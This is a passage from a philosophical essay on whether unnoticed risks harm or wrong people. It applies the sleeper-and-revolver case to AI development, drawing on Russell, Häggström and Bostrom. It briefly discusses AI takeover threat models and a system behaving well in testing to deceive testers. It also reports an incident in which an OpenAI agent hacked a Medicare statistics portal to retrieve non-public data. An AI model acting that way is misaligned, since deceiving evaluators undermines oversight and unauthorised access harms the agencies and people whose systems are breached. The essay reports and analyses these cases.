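Research on how people perceive victims may explain why the sleeper seems to have been harmed. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) that people see victims even in acts that researchers have designed to be harmless. On their theory, dyadic morality, people understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles, an agent who does something and a victim who suffers it, so they imagine a victim when a story has only a wrongdoer.

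Gray, Schein and Ward ran five studies on acts that break taboos without hurting anyone. Participants tended to say that such acts had victims, especially when they had to answer quickly. Reading about the acts also brought ideas of harm to mind and led people to perceive more suffering. If people invented victims to justify a verdict they had already reached, one would expect them to report more victims when they had time to think. Gray, Schein and Ward concluded that people perceive harm in such acts automatically.

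The theory reinterprets an older finding by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex. Stanley et al. (2019) recount that people who condemned the pair usually mentioned harms such as psychological distress, even though the story said nobody was harmed. When the experimenter rejected these reasons, most still insisted the act was wrong. Haidt and others took this to show that people can find an act wrong without thinking it harmful. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The theory of dyadic morality*, deny that people intuitively recognise any harmless wrongs, so on their view the participants did not really believe that nobody was harmed.

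This suggests a debunking argument against the harm account, meaning an argument that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. People think the shooter did something terrible. If judging an act terrible automatically makes them see somebody suffering, they will feel that the sleeper was harmed even if she was not, so their feeling is no evidence that she was.

The argument has some force against anyone who relies on the feeling alone. But the sleeper's case is rather different from the taboo acts, because nobody has to invent her. She is really there, with a gun at her head. A person might call her a victim only in the thin sense that Cabezas describes, meaning that the act was done to her, without thinking that her life went any worse.

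Critics made a related complaint about the theory itself in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, accusing Gray and his colleagues of a bait-and-switch in which "harm" expands to cover personal, group, institutional and even spiritual damage. If ordinary people use the word that broadly, many who say the sleeper was harmed may only mean that the shooter wronged her. In that case they would not be mistaken, but their answers would not support the harm account either.

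Other critics doubt that the two-role template explains moral judgement in general. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, argued that it may be too simple to account for several recent findings. An innocent intention seems to excuse people less when the act is disgusting than when it is harmful, which would be surprising if people judged both by the harm they see. Critics of this evidence attribute the difference to the stories used, since drinking urine is odder than poisoning a colleague and usually affects only the person who does it.

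Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, tested this by repeating an experiment that had found no clear difference. Their version used 234 participants and fourteen pairs of better-matched acts, such as farting in a crowded lift and pressing all its buttons. They found a small but significant difference, and found one in the original data too when they reanalysed it with a statistical model better suited to rating scales. They add that a single system working differently for different kinds of act could produce the same result, so some form of the dyadic theory remains possible.

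The debunking argument may also cast doubt on the feeling that the shooter wronged the sleeper, which its users may want to keep. If people automatically assume that any bad act has a victim, they may just as automatically assume that someone has a complaint. This would help the agent-focused account more than the wronging account. Defenders of the wronging account can answer that they have arguments for the sleeper's complaint, such as Kumar's about what sleeping people may expect of others. But Finkelstein and Oberdiek also have arguments for the harm account, and showing where a feeling comes from doesn't refute any of these arguments.

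Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) give a reason to doubt that victims explain so much of moral condemnation. They found that being repelled by an action predicted condemnation better than being upset by the victim's suffering did. Aiming a revolver at a sleeping woman's head is repellent whatever the odds that it fires. This might partly explain why Smith's readers condemn low-risk roulette but not a toaster used with malice.

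### An experiment on the sleeper

There appears to be no published experiment in which ordinary people judge the sleeper case, or in which they say separately whether a person exposed to an unnoticed risk was harmed and whether she was wronged, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

The experimenters would first need to check that people can tell being harmed from being wronged. The man who naps in a stranger's bed wrongs the owner without obviously harming her, while a falling branch that breaks her arm does her harm but no wrong. Anyone who gives the same answers for both cases is using the words too loosely to be much help. It would also be useful to ask plainer questions. For harm, the experimenters could ask whether the sleeper's life went any worse than it would have if the shooter had stayed away. For wronging, they could ask whether she in particular would be entitled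 to an apology if she learned what had happened.

Four groups would then each read a different version. The first would read the sleeper case, and the second would read the same story with a blank that the shooter takes for a live round. The third would read about an undetected heart condition with the same one-in-six chance of killing the woman, and the fourth about a housemate who reasonably thinks the revolver is a toy. Each version has to continue to the end of the woman's long life, and participants should say afterwards whether they believed that she never found out and that the shooter never came back. Otherwise their answers may reflect dangers that the story excludes.

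If the sleeper seems harmed because she was in objective danger, people should say that her life went worse with the live round than with the blank, and that the heart condition also made it go worse. If she seems wronged but not harmed, they should say that she is owed an apology but that her life went no worse. Answers about the toy gun would show whether her complaint depends on what the housemate knew.

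The agent-focused account is harder to test, because angry participants may use any rating scale to express their anger at the shooter. Half of them could therefore rate the shooter's character before answering any questions about the sleeper. People can judge an act separately from the character of the person who did it. Uhlmann and Zhu describe a study in which participants blamed a man more for attacking a woman than for attacking her cat, but thought the attack on the cat was a clearer sign that he lacked empathy. If participants who have already condemned the shooter's character no longer say that the sleeper is owed an apology, the complaint they attributed to her was probably a way of condemning the shooter. If they still say she is owed one, the agent-focused account does not describe their judgement.

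Some participants should also have to answer within a few seconds, while others have to wait. If the dyadic theory is right, more people in the hurried group will say the sleeper was harmed. A difference would not prove the hurried answers wrong, but they would be weak evidence of harm if people tend to drop the belief after a minute's thought.

People may also react to the gun itself, so the experimenters should add other unnoticed risks, such as a housemate who knowingly leaves a faulty gas heater running for fun. Sweetman and McManus mention a rule of thumb that an analysis meant to generalise beyond the stories used needs at least twenty scenarios. Participants should also come from several countries. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Morality of mentality and culture*, replicated an earlier finding that American Protestants, but not American Jews, judge immoral thoughts as negatively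 as immoral actions. They also found that Americans generally condemned such thoughts less than members of the same religion elsewhere did. How much people blame the shooter's attitude may well vary with religion and country too.

Suppose most people, given time to think, said the sleeper's life had gone worse. This would show that their view of her welfare responds to the risk, but not that the view is correct. A hedonist who thinks the deceived wife came to no harm already disagrees with most people about welfare, so a survey will not change her mind.

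Kneer and Machery say that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck does not arise, because most people do not judge lucky and unlucky agents differently. They come close to overlooking that most people could be wrong. But philosophers who treat a judgement as evidence because nearly everyone shares it have reason to care whether nearly everyone does. Smith says that the sleeper would surely think the shooter had violated her rights, which is partly a prediction about what people in her position would say. If most participants denied that she had any complaint, the wronging account could still be true, but its defenders could no longer start from her complaint as something everyone accepts.

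## AI development described as Russian roulette: what matches and what does not

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, said that governments are letting private AI companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". AFP published the interview in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, and Bove (2026) reported it for Fortune in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Russell fears that AI systems will take control and that human civilisation will be collateral damage.

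He had made the comparison more fully two months earlier, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He said that company heads are "coming into our houses, putting a gun to the head of our children" without permission. This is very nearly the sleeper case, except that it involves billions of sleepers instead of one.

### The odds that company heads have given

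Russell also said on the podcast that the odds of extinction are worse than in Russian roulette, even according to the people building the technology. He attributed an estimate of 25 per cent to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one of 30 per cent to Elon Musk. Both are higher than the risk of death in a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, which is about 17 per cent.

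The company heads have conceded a serious danger, but the numbers they have given fall on both sides of one in six. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Olle Häggström, 2025) traces Amodei's figure to a 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, where he gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent. He was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse of AI or conflict over it, which is broader than extinction. Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 per cent at a public event in 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us", and both he and Amodei signed a public statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI.

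Other researchers tend to give lower figures for extinction. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the median forecast is often around 5 per cent, which is like having one bullet in a revolver with twenty chambers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster comparable to extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control.

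In his February 2026 interview with AFP, Russell said that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand that future systems could overpower people. AFP notes that staff who spoke out about ethical concerns have publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The company heads have warned of the danger themselves, so they can't easily plead ignorance, much as the shooter can't claim to have thought the gun was a toy. Their warnings are weaker evidence of the danger's size. Anyone can work out the evidence-relative risk in roulette by counting the chambers, but nobody can do this for AI, and even a well-informed person's guess may be far too high or too low.

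But not knowing the odds is a poor excuse for taking the risk. If a stranger gave the shooter a revolver without saying how many bullets it held, the shooter could hardly defend pulling the trigger by saying the risk was uncertain. Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they have failed to do so.

### The taxi driver at the bridge

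Häggström himself compares Altman, deciding in 2025 whether to release the AI model GPT-5, to a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The annoyed driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would say no.

Häggström mentions three differences between the cases. The odds at the bridge are known, far more is at stake with AI, and the driver asks his passengers first. He thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is doubtful for the stakes, because the possible benefits of AI are also much greater than five minutes saved. Häggström recognises this but thinks the possible loss is still many orders of magnitude greater than the gain.

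The taxi driver is a better match for a company head than the shooter is, because he takes the risk to get somewhere and will die too if he misjudges the jump. Russell likewise says that the heads of AI companies are endangering themselves and their families. The shooter risks only the sleeper's life, which is part of what makes the act so contemptuous. A person who accepts the same chance of death for himself may be reckless, but he isn't treating other people's lives as worth less than his own. But sharing a danger does not entitle him to impose it, and the passengers could still refuse the jump. Company heads may also gain money and fame that the others at risk will not.

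The companies' purposes also differ from the shooter's. A shooter who plays for the thrill needs the gun to be loaded, whereas the companies are not seeking danger. Häggström suggests that they are driven by a belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, a belief that it matters for humanity which company gets there first, overconfidence about solving the safety problems, and commercial pressure. He adds that explaining what the companies do does not excuse it.

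### Thirty-five releases

The shooter plays only one round, whereas AI companies release one model after another. Häggström points out that a risk someone might accept once can become intolerable when repeated. He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it to mean the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent.

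Suppose Altman accepted a 2 per cent risk for GPT-5, and every company then did the same for each later model. If each release has a 98 per cent chance of going safely, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. That is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of survival falls below half after four rounds.

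Aaronson's 2 per cent was for AI development as a whole. If 35 equally dangerous releases carried a total risk of 2 per cent, each would carry a risk of about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that every release carries a new risk of the same size, like a fresh spin of the cylinder. But if the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a standard training method works on very capable systems, many safe releases might add little to the total risk. Each model may also be more dangerous than the last because it can do more. The risk would then rise with each release, as it does when someone keeps pulling the trigger without spinning the cylinder again. The odds go from one in six to one in five to one in four, and the gun is certain to fire by the sixth pull. A long run of safe releases is therefore reassuring only if later systems are dangerous in much the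 same ways as earlier ones.

### Surgery on a dying patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with roulette. He thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery, but will soon die of the disease without it, and will gain many more years of better health if it succeeds. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

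AI development differs from the sleeper case in an important way, because the sleeper had nothing to gain from the trigger pull and would have been safe that night if the shooter had stayed away.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, (1 − *x*) × 60 would have to be greater than 40, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent, which is still above the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette.

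Bostrom uses his other models to work out how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. At the death rate he assumes, people have roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a one-year wait. Suppose an immediate launch would carry the revolver's one-in-six chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. Waiting a year would reduce the danger by less than 2 percentage points, and by Bostrom's formula it would be best to launch immediately. If research removed a fifth of the remaining danger each year, it would be best to wait a little under two and a half years, until the risk was just below 10 per cent.

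After adding further complications, Bostrom tends to favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

The models include only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work had emphasised, and that Bostrom also ignores much of what living people care about and doesn't address consent. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery comparison leaves the patient's own preferences out of the decision. People may want the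 world not to end, for example, even if they will not be there to see it. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the models' perspective, all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out as one part of a more complicated view.

Another commenter complained that the assumptions settle the answer. If only the present generation's lifespan matters and only AI can extend it greatly, a huge gamble will naturally come out ahead. Others questioned the list of possible outcomes. Powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death, and a patient would want to know if an operation carried such a risk. Medical research might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a reason to wait longer.

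The comparison with surgery also represents humanity as one patient. Bostrom acknowledges that elderly and ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people. Surgery on a man with heart disease doesn't endanger his healthy daughter, but launching superintelligence to help him would. The risk is less like emergency surgery for a healthy twenty-year-old, though she might still gain centuries of life if all went well. Surgeons also normally need the patient's consent, even when the odds are excellent.

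### Does arguing about the odds concede too much?

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker says that people who object to AI on principle face a dilemma. Driving to work or talking to someone while carrying the flu might also kill someone, so the fact that AI could kill people is not enough to show that building it is wrong. But anyone who argues about which numbers to believe has, Decker says, "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong.

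This does not follow, because theories that reject consequentialism can also take account of odds. Kumar discounts people's reasons for objecting to a risk by how likely the harm is, and McCarthy similarly measures the burden a risk places on the person who has a right against it. Neither thinks that every act is justified if its total benefit is large enough. Häggström also takes account of odds, since he would not mind if the taxi driver did something with a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of a fatal crash.

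Decker's point is a problem for one use of the roulette comparison. People condemn the shooter without asking how enjoyable the game was. If Russell means that AI companies are acting wrongly in the same way, it hardly matters whether the probability is 25 per cent or 5. But if his argument depends on the numbers, Bostrom can reply with numbers about the benefits, and they are then disagreeing about how to weigh the risks against the benefits. Russell could avoid this by relying on the lack of permission, which he also mentions, but he would then have to explain why other technologies that endanger people without their permission are acceptable.

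### One gun aimed at everyone

An AI catastrophe also differs from most everyday risks because it might strike everyone together. Smith discusses McCarthy's example of a man who secretly gets rid of a toxic chemical. If he pours it into a pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure. If he pours it into a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose these risks are independent, so that harm to one person doesn't change the chance of harm to another. The chance that nobody is harmed is then 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person is harmed. Smith thinks the river is the worse choice, although each person downstream is in much less danger than the neighbour would be.

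Now suppose that the chemical will harm either all million people or none of them. Each person's risk is still one in a million, but the chance that anybody is harmed falls from 63 per cent to one in a million. Because that is now a chance of a million victims, the expected number of victims is still one, and the chemical is not close to harmless.

If eight billion people each played a separate round of Russian roulette, about 1.3 billion would almost certainly die. If a single round decided whether all of them lived or died, there would be a five-in-six chance that nobody died and a one-in-six chance that everybody did. Bostrom treats these as equally bad in his models, since he says that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Each person faces the same odds either way, but separate rounds would leave billions of survivors to carry on, while a single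 round might leave no one. This is why his choice to leave out future generations matters so much.

Independent risks also tend to give warning, while a single gun aimed at everyone might give none. After the first few deaths downstream, someone might test the water and stop the man before he poured in more. Russell said on The Diary Of A CEO that the head of a leading AI company had told him the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate AI.

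But multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves serious weight, but he won't condemn a release on that calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat very small chances of very large losses.

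### More than one hand on the trigger

The shooter could have stayed at home, but Russell told AFP that he believes every head of a major AI company "wants to disarm" and cannot do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell also testified in Musk's 2026 court case against Altman that leaders in the field had spoken of a race they could not pull out of.

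This gives them some excuse, but less than the housemate had when a criminal threatened to kill his daughter. Losing a job as a chief executive is not comparable to losing a child. A better defence is that one company would do little good by withdrawing, but whether this is true depends on how the risks combine.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this with a game between two developers. Each decides whether to start a process in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. A developer that starts it gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both. The table gives one developer's payoffs, assuming that the damage adds up if both start and that the payoff is zero if neither does.

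| | The other starts | The other holds off |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You hold off | −*r* | 0 |

Starting makes you better off by 1 − *r* whatever the other developer does, so if *r* is less than 1, both will start. But if *r* is also more than one-half, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is below zero, so both are worse off than if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both lose as a result.

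The result changes if the damage can happen only once, such as the end of humanity, and a second process does not make it more likely. Each developer then gets 1 − *r* if both start. Once the other developer has started, you gain by joining in, however large *r* is. But if *r* is more than 1, you would not want to start first, so two developers who trusted each other would both hold off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion about rival states. Both would rather pause together than race, though each fears pausing alone, and if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing becomes the better choice.

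People may have grounds to complain about someone who joins in, even if joining adds no danger. Suppose two people are standing over the sleeper with one revolver between them, and each knows that if he does not pull the trigger, the other will. The one who pulls it makes her no less safe than she would otherwise have been, yet few people would accept this as a defence. He would have a better defence if he had taken the gun from someone who was about to load three bullets, and had pulled the trigger with only one loaded. Some AI companies see themselves in roughly this way. But as Häggström recounts, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. If each new company adds a gun of its own, its founders' good intentions may not make anyone safer.

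### A round that has not finished

In the sleeper case, the chamber was empty and the danger is over. Nobody yet knows whether AI development will also end without harm. If it leads to a catastrophe, the victims will suffer an outcome harm, and explaining what was bad about it will not require a theory of pure risk.

Some parts of the story are already closer to the sleeper case. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said in the technical report that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. No takeover followed, and Häggström compares the release with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, though a report dated 1946 still called further work on the question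 "highly desirable". We now know that it could not have happened. The test was more like a round of roulette with a blank cartridge, in which the danger existed only relative to what the people in charge knew.

It may also be hard to tell when an AI system has turned out to be safe. A revolver clicks when the chamber is empty, but no set of tests covers every situation in which an AI system will be used. Häggström also warns that a capable system might behave well during testing to deceive its testers.

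Governments deciding whether to restrict AI development are in much the same position as the neighbour who finds the shooter at the bedside. They have to act before anyone knows whether the gun will fire. The possibility of mass death is reason enough to consider stepping in, whether or not exposure to the risk is itself a harm. Unlike the neighbour, they also have to consider what people would lose if they stopped development that might have saved lives.

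## People who do not know about AI risk: what their ignorance changes

The sleeper does not know about the revolver because she is asleep and the shooter tells nobody. Most people who know nothing about the dangers of AI are ignorant for other reasons, since they are awake and AI companies have published warnings. The reason for their ignorance can affect what grounds they have for complaint.

People can be unaware of a danger in at least four ways. Whoever creates it may hide it, as the shooter does. It may be public but go unnoticed, as if the shooter had announced the game in a magazine that the sleeper doesn't read. People may hear of it and not believe it, like a woman who wakes, sees the revolver and takes it for a toy. And some people, such as babies, cannot understand it. Someone who hides a danger is responsible for both the danger and the victim's ignorance of it, so the victim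 may have a second complaint.

### Who has heard of the danger and who is worried

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they had already heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of the issue, comes closest by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years and counting how many mention AI, robots or computers. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest survey, in 2026. The group recruits only 300 people online and calls its method rough. Some of the other 66 per cent may know about AI risk but think first of nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. Rethink Priorities describes an earlier Dutch survey of this kind, in which the figure was about 11 per cent.

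Far more people say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. Almost three in four Americans said something similar in a poll covered by International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In September 2026, Politico published a poll of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, summarised in Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. Depending on the country, 55 to 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22 to 33 per cent thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

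These answers do not show how many people already knew of the danger, because the question tells respondents about it. They do suggest that a sizeable minority would not believe in the danger if they heard of it. Publicity also convinces some groups more than others. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

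Less is known about poorer countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported by Futurism, roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with only 14 and 12 per cent in two other countries. People who have heard little about AI have presumably heard little about its dangers. Even people who worry about AI may not be worried that it will kill them. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). But *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries in which people were pessimistic about jobs and inequality. A large part of the world's population has probably never considered whether AI might kill them.

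### The night the atmosphere did not ignite

In July 1945, almost everyone on Earth was unaware of a danger that a few physicists had examined and dismissed. Three years earlier, Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Emil Konopinski demonstrated that it could not happen. The physicists' main argument was that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. In the last hours before the test, Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on whether it would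 destroy the world. When James Conant, one of the project's leaders, felt the heat of the flash, he thought for a moment that it had.

The public was not told before the test about the possibility that a bomb might set off a chain reaction in the air, and the physicists' report on the question remained classified until 1973. But within a year of the test, Bethe (1946) mentioned "much public discussion" of it.

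It is hard to see how the danger of ignition harmed everyone then alive. Nobody was worse off because of it, and nowhere on Earth became less safe. The laws of physics ruled ignition out, so the objective risk was zero and even Stefánsson's kind of risk harm could not occur. Bowen's safety condition gives no one a complaint either, because it excludes possibilities that break the laws of nature.

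On Kumar's theory, the answer depends on what the physicists had reason to believe. If they had gone ahead as soon as Teller raised the problem, without checking his calculations, they would have wronged everyone, because people may expect others not to risk igniting the atmosphere. But they did check, and the remaining risk was mainly that they had made a mistake. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the danger "fairly definitively refuted" but asks what people would now think of running a three-in-a-million risk of global catastrophe in those circumstances. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Someone in a neutral country, with little to gain from the bomb, could reasonably have objected to that. If the physicists had good reason to regard ignition as impossible, there was no such risk to object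 to. This seems closer to the truth, so the test probably did not wrong the whole world, though it came closer to wronging the world than to harming it.

The people of New Mexico have a much stronger complaint, because the bomb also produced radioactive fallout. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* describes how the organisers considered waiting for a storm to pass, which would have made the test much safer, but more local residents would have been awake and might have seen the secret operation. These residents were almost literally in the sleeper's position. Later studies attributed several hundred cancers to the fallout. The people who fell ill suffered an outcome harm, while neighbours who escaped illness and never learned of the danger faced a pure risk. Both groups could complain that the organisers had kept them ignorant of a real danger.

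### The office cleaners

In March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that infected people had used those rooms. Amazon had gone to great lengths to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. Ms Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, said she would not have gone in for her shift if she had known. She did not catch the virus, though some cleaners at other Amazon sites fell seriously ill.

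Unlike the sleeper, who was not deciding anything, Ms Carrion was deciding whether to go to work, and by keeping quiet, her employers in effect decided for her. She would have a complaint about this even if the office had turned out to be free of the virus. This is the second complaint people have when someone hides a danger from them, and it holds even if the risk itself is not a harm.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, explain what happened to her as domination. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if they do not live under anyone's unchecked power. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on people dominates them when it leaves their safety at the mercy of someone who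 can act at will and with impunity. A single imposition can dominate someone even if nobody gets hurt and the victim isn't frightened.

This account applies to people who have never heard of AI risk. A farmer who doesn't know that AI companies exist depends on their caution as much as the companies' critics do. How far the companies dominate her depends on how well courts, regulators and the public can restrain them.

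One objection is that drivers, and even people throwing a frisbee in a park, also put strangers at some risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination always counts against an act, but that the act's benefits can outweigh it. This seems to conflict with their remark elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. It also gives AI developers a possible defence, since they can say that the benefits of AI will be enormous. Maheshwari and Nyholm do not think that Ms Carrion's wages outweighed her complaint, but they do not explain how large a benefit would have to be to outweigh domination.

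### The Medicare breach

Something like the cleaners' situation arose on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) hacked a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, without the safeguards it usually puts on public models. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get into another agency's data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

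OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying much the same. So the break-in resembles the case of the man who naps in a stranger's bed. Services Australia could complain that the agent entered its system without permission, even if it did no damage. Individual patients have a weaker case. Bowen's safety condition might give them grounds for complaint if the agent could easily have reached their records, but if the portal held only statistics, it is not clear that the break-in put them at risk.

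The delay in telling the agency matters more here than the break-in. Apparently nobody knew about the incident until OpenAI's security team found it, and until then OpenAI was a little like a sleepwalker who leaves a gun within reach. OpenAI knew by 12 August, but the agency did not find out for another 29 days, during which it could not fix a weakness that other intruders might have used. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

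### Which unaware people have a complaint

The table shows what each explanation of the sleeper's complaint implies for people who do not know about AI risk. It covers only the case where AI development ends without the catastrophe, because otherwise the victims could complain of an outcome harm.

| Basis of the complaint | Unaware adults | Babies |
|---|---|---|
| A frustrated wish not to be at risk | Those who would object if asked | None |
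| Lost safe options | All, if a danger that is everywhere takes options away | None |
| Safety in close possibilities | All, if a catastrophe could easily have happened | All, on the same condition |
| What people may expect of others | All, if developers take too little care | All, if someone can object for them |
| Freedom from domination | All, as far as nobody can check the developers | None |
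| The developers' fault alone | None | None |

The farmer has never thought about AI, but if asked, she would surely say that she does not want companies to gamble with her life, and for Bowen that is enough for her to have the wish. Her neighbour might answer differently. In Politico's poll, between 31 and 40 per cent of people in each country favoured building more powerful models for their benefits, and some of them would presumably accept the risk. If her neighbour would accept it too, then on the desire view AI development would harm the farmer but not her neighbour.

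Oberdiek's trap made only one side of a path unsafe. An AI catastrophe could reach people whatever they chose, so if the danger takes away any safe options, it takes away all of them. It is hard to believe that billions of people who freely choose their work and their friends have lost their autonomy without noticing. Many have lost the chance to object, prepare or vote on the matter, but only because they do not know about the danger. Telling them would give them that chance, even if the risk stayed the same.

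On Bowen's safety condition, whether the people at risk have a complaint does not depend on what they know. But there may be nobody who knows whether they have one. Suppose researchers eventually discover that AI systems of the kind people feared could never have taken control, just as the atmosphere could never have ignited. Then there would have been no close possibility of a catastrophe, and the developers would have violated nobody's right against such a possibility, however recklessly they behaved.

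Kumar's theory gives the most convincing answer for an unaware population. He asks what people in a certain position may expect of others, and someone can be entitled to expect something without having thought about it, as the sleeper was. The theory also covers people who have heard of the danger and do not believe it. If a woman takes the revolver for a toy and goes back to sleep, she has at most agreed to a game with a toy. What the shooter owes her depends on his knowledge that the gun is real, not on her mistake. By the same reasoning, developers who think AI might kill everyone cannot rely on other people's belief that it won't.

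Unlike the shooter, some developers publish warnings about the danger. This counts in their favour, because it lets governments and critics intervene and means the developers are not deceiving anyone about that danger, but it does not give them permission to impose it. If the shooter had pinned a notice to the bedroom door, the sleeper could no longer complain that he had kept the game secret, but she could still complain about the game. On the agent-focused account, candour makes the developers' conduct better in one respect but also shows that they understood the danger, and neither point gives the farmer a complaint of her own.

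### Can anyone consent for people who do not know?

Doctors ask patients for informed consent before dangerous treatments. Häggström thinks it at first seems immoral for Altman to risk his life without such consent, but he doubts that the medical idea can apply to technologies that affect everybody. He takes the problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person could veto a project, hardly any large project could go ahead, and much of the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. But if people had no veto, Hansson thinks it would be wrong to speak of informed consent, because individuals would be left "without the right to opt out".

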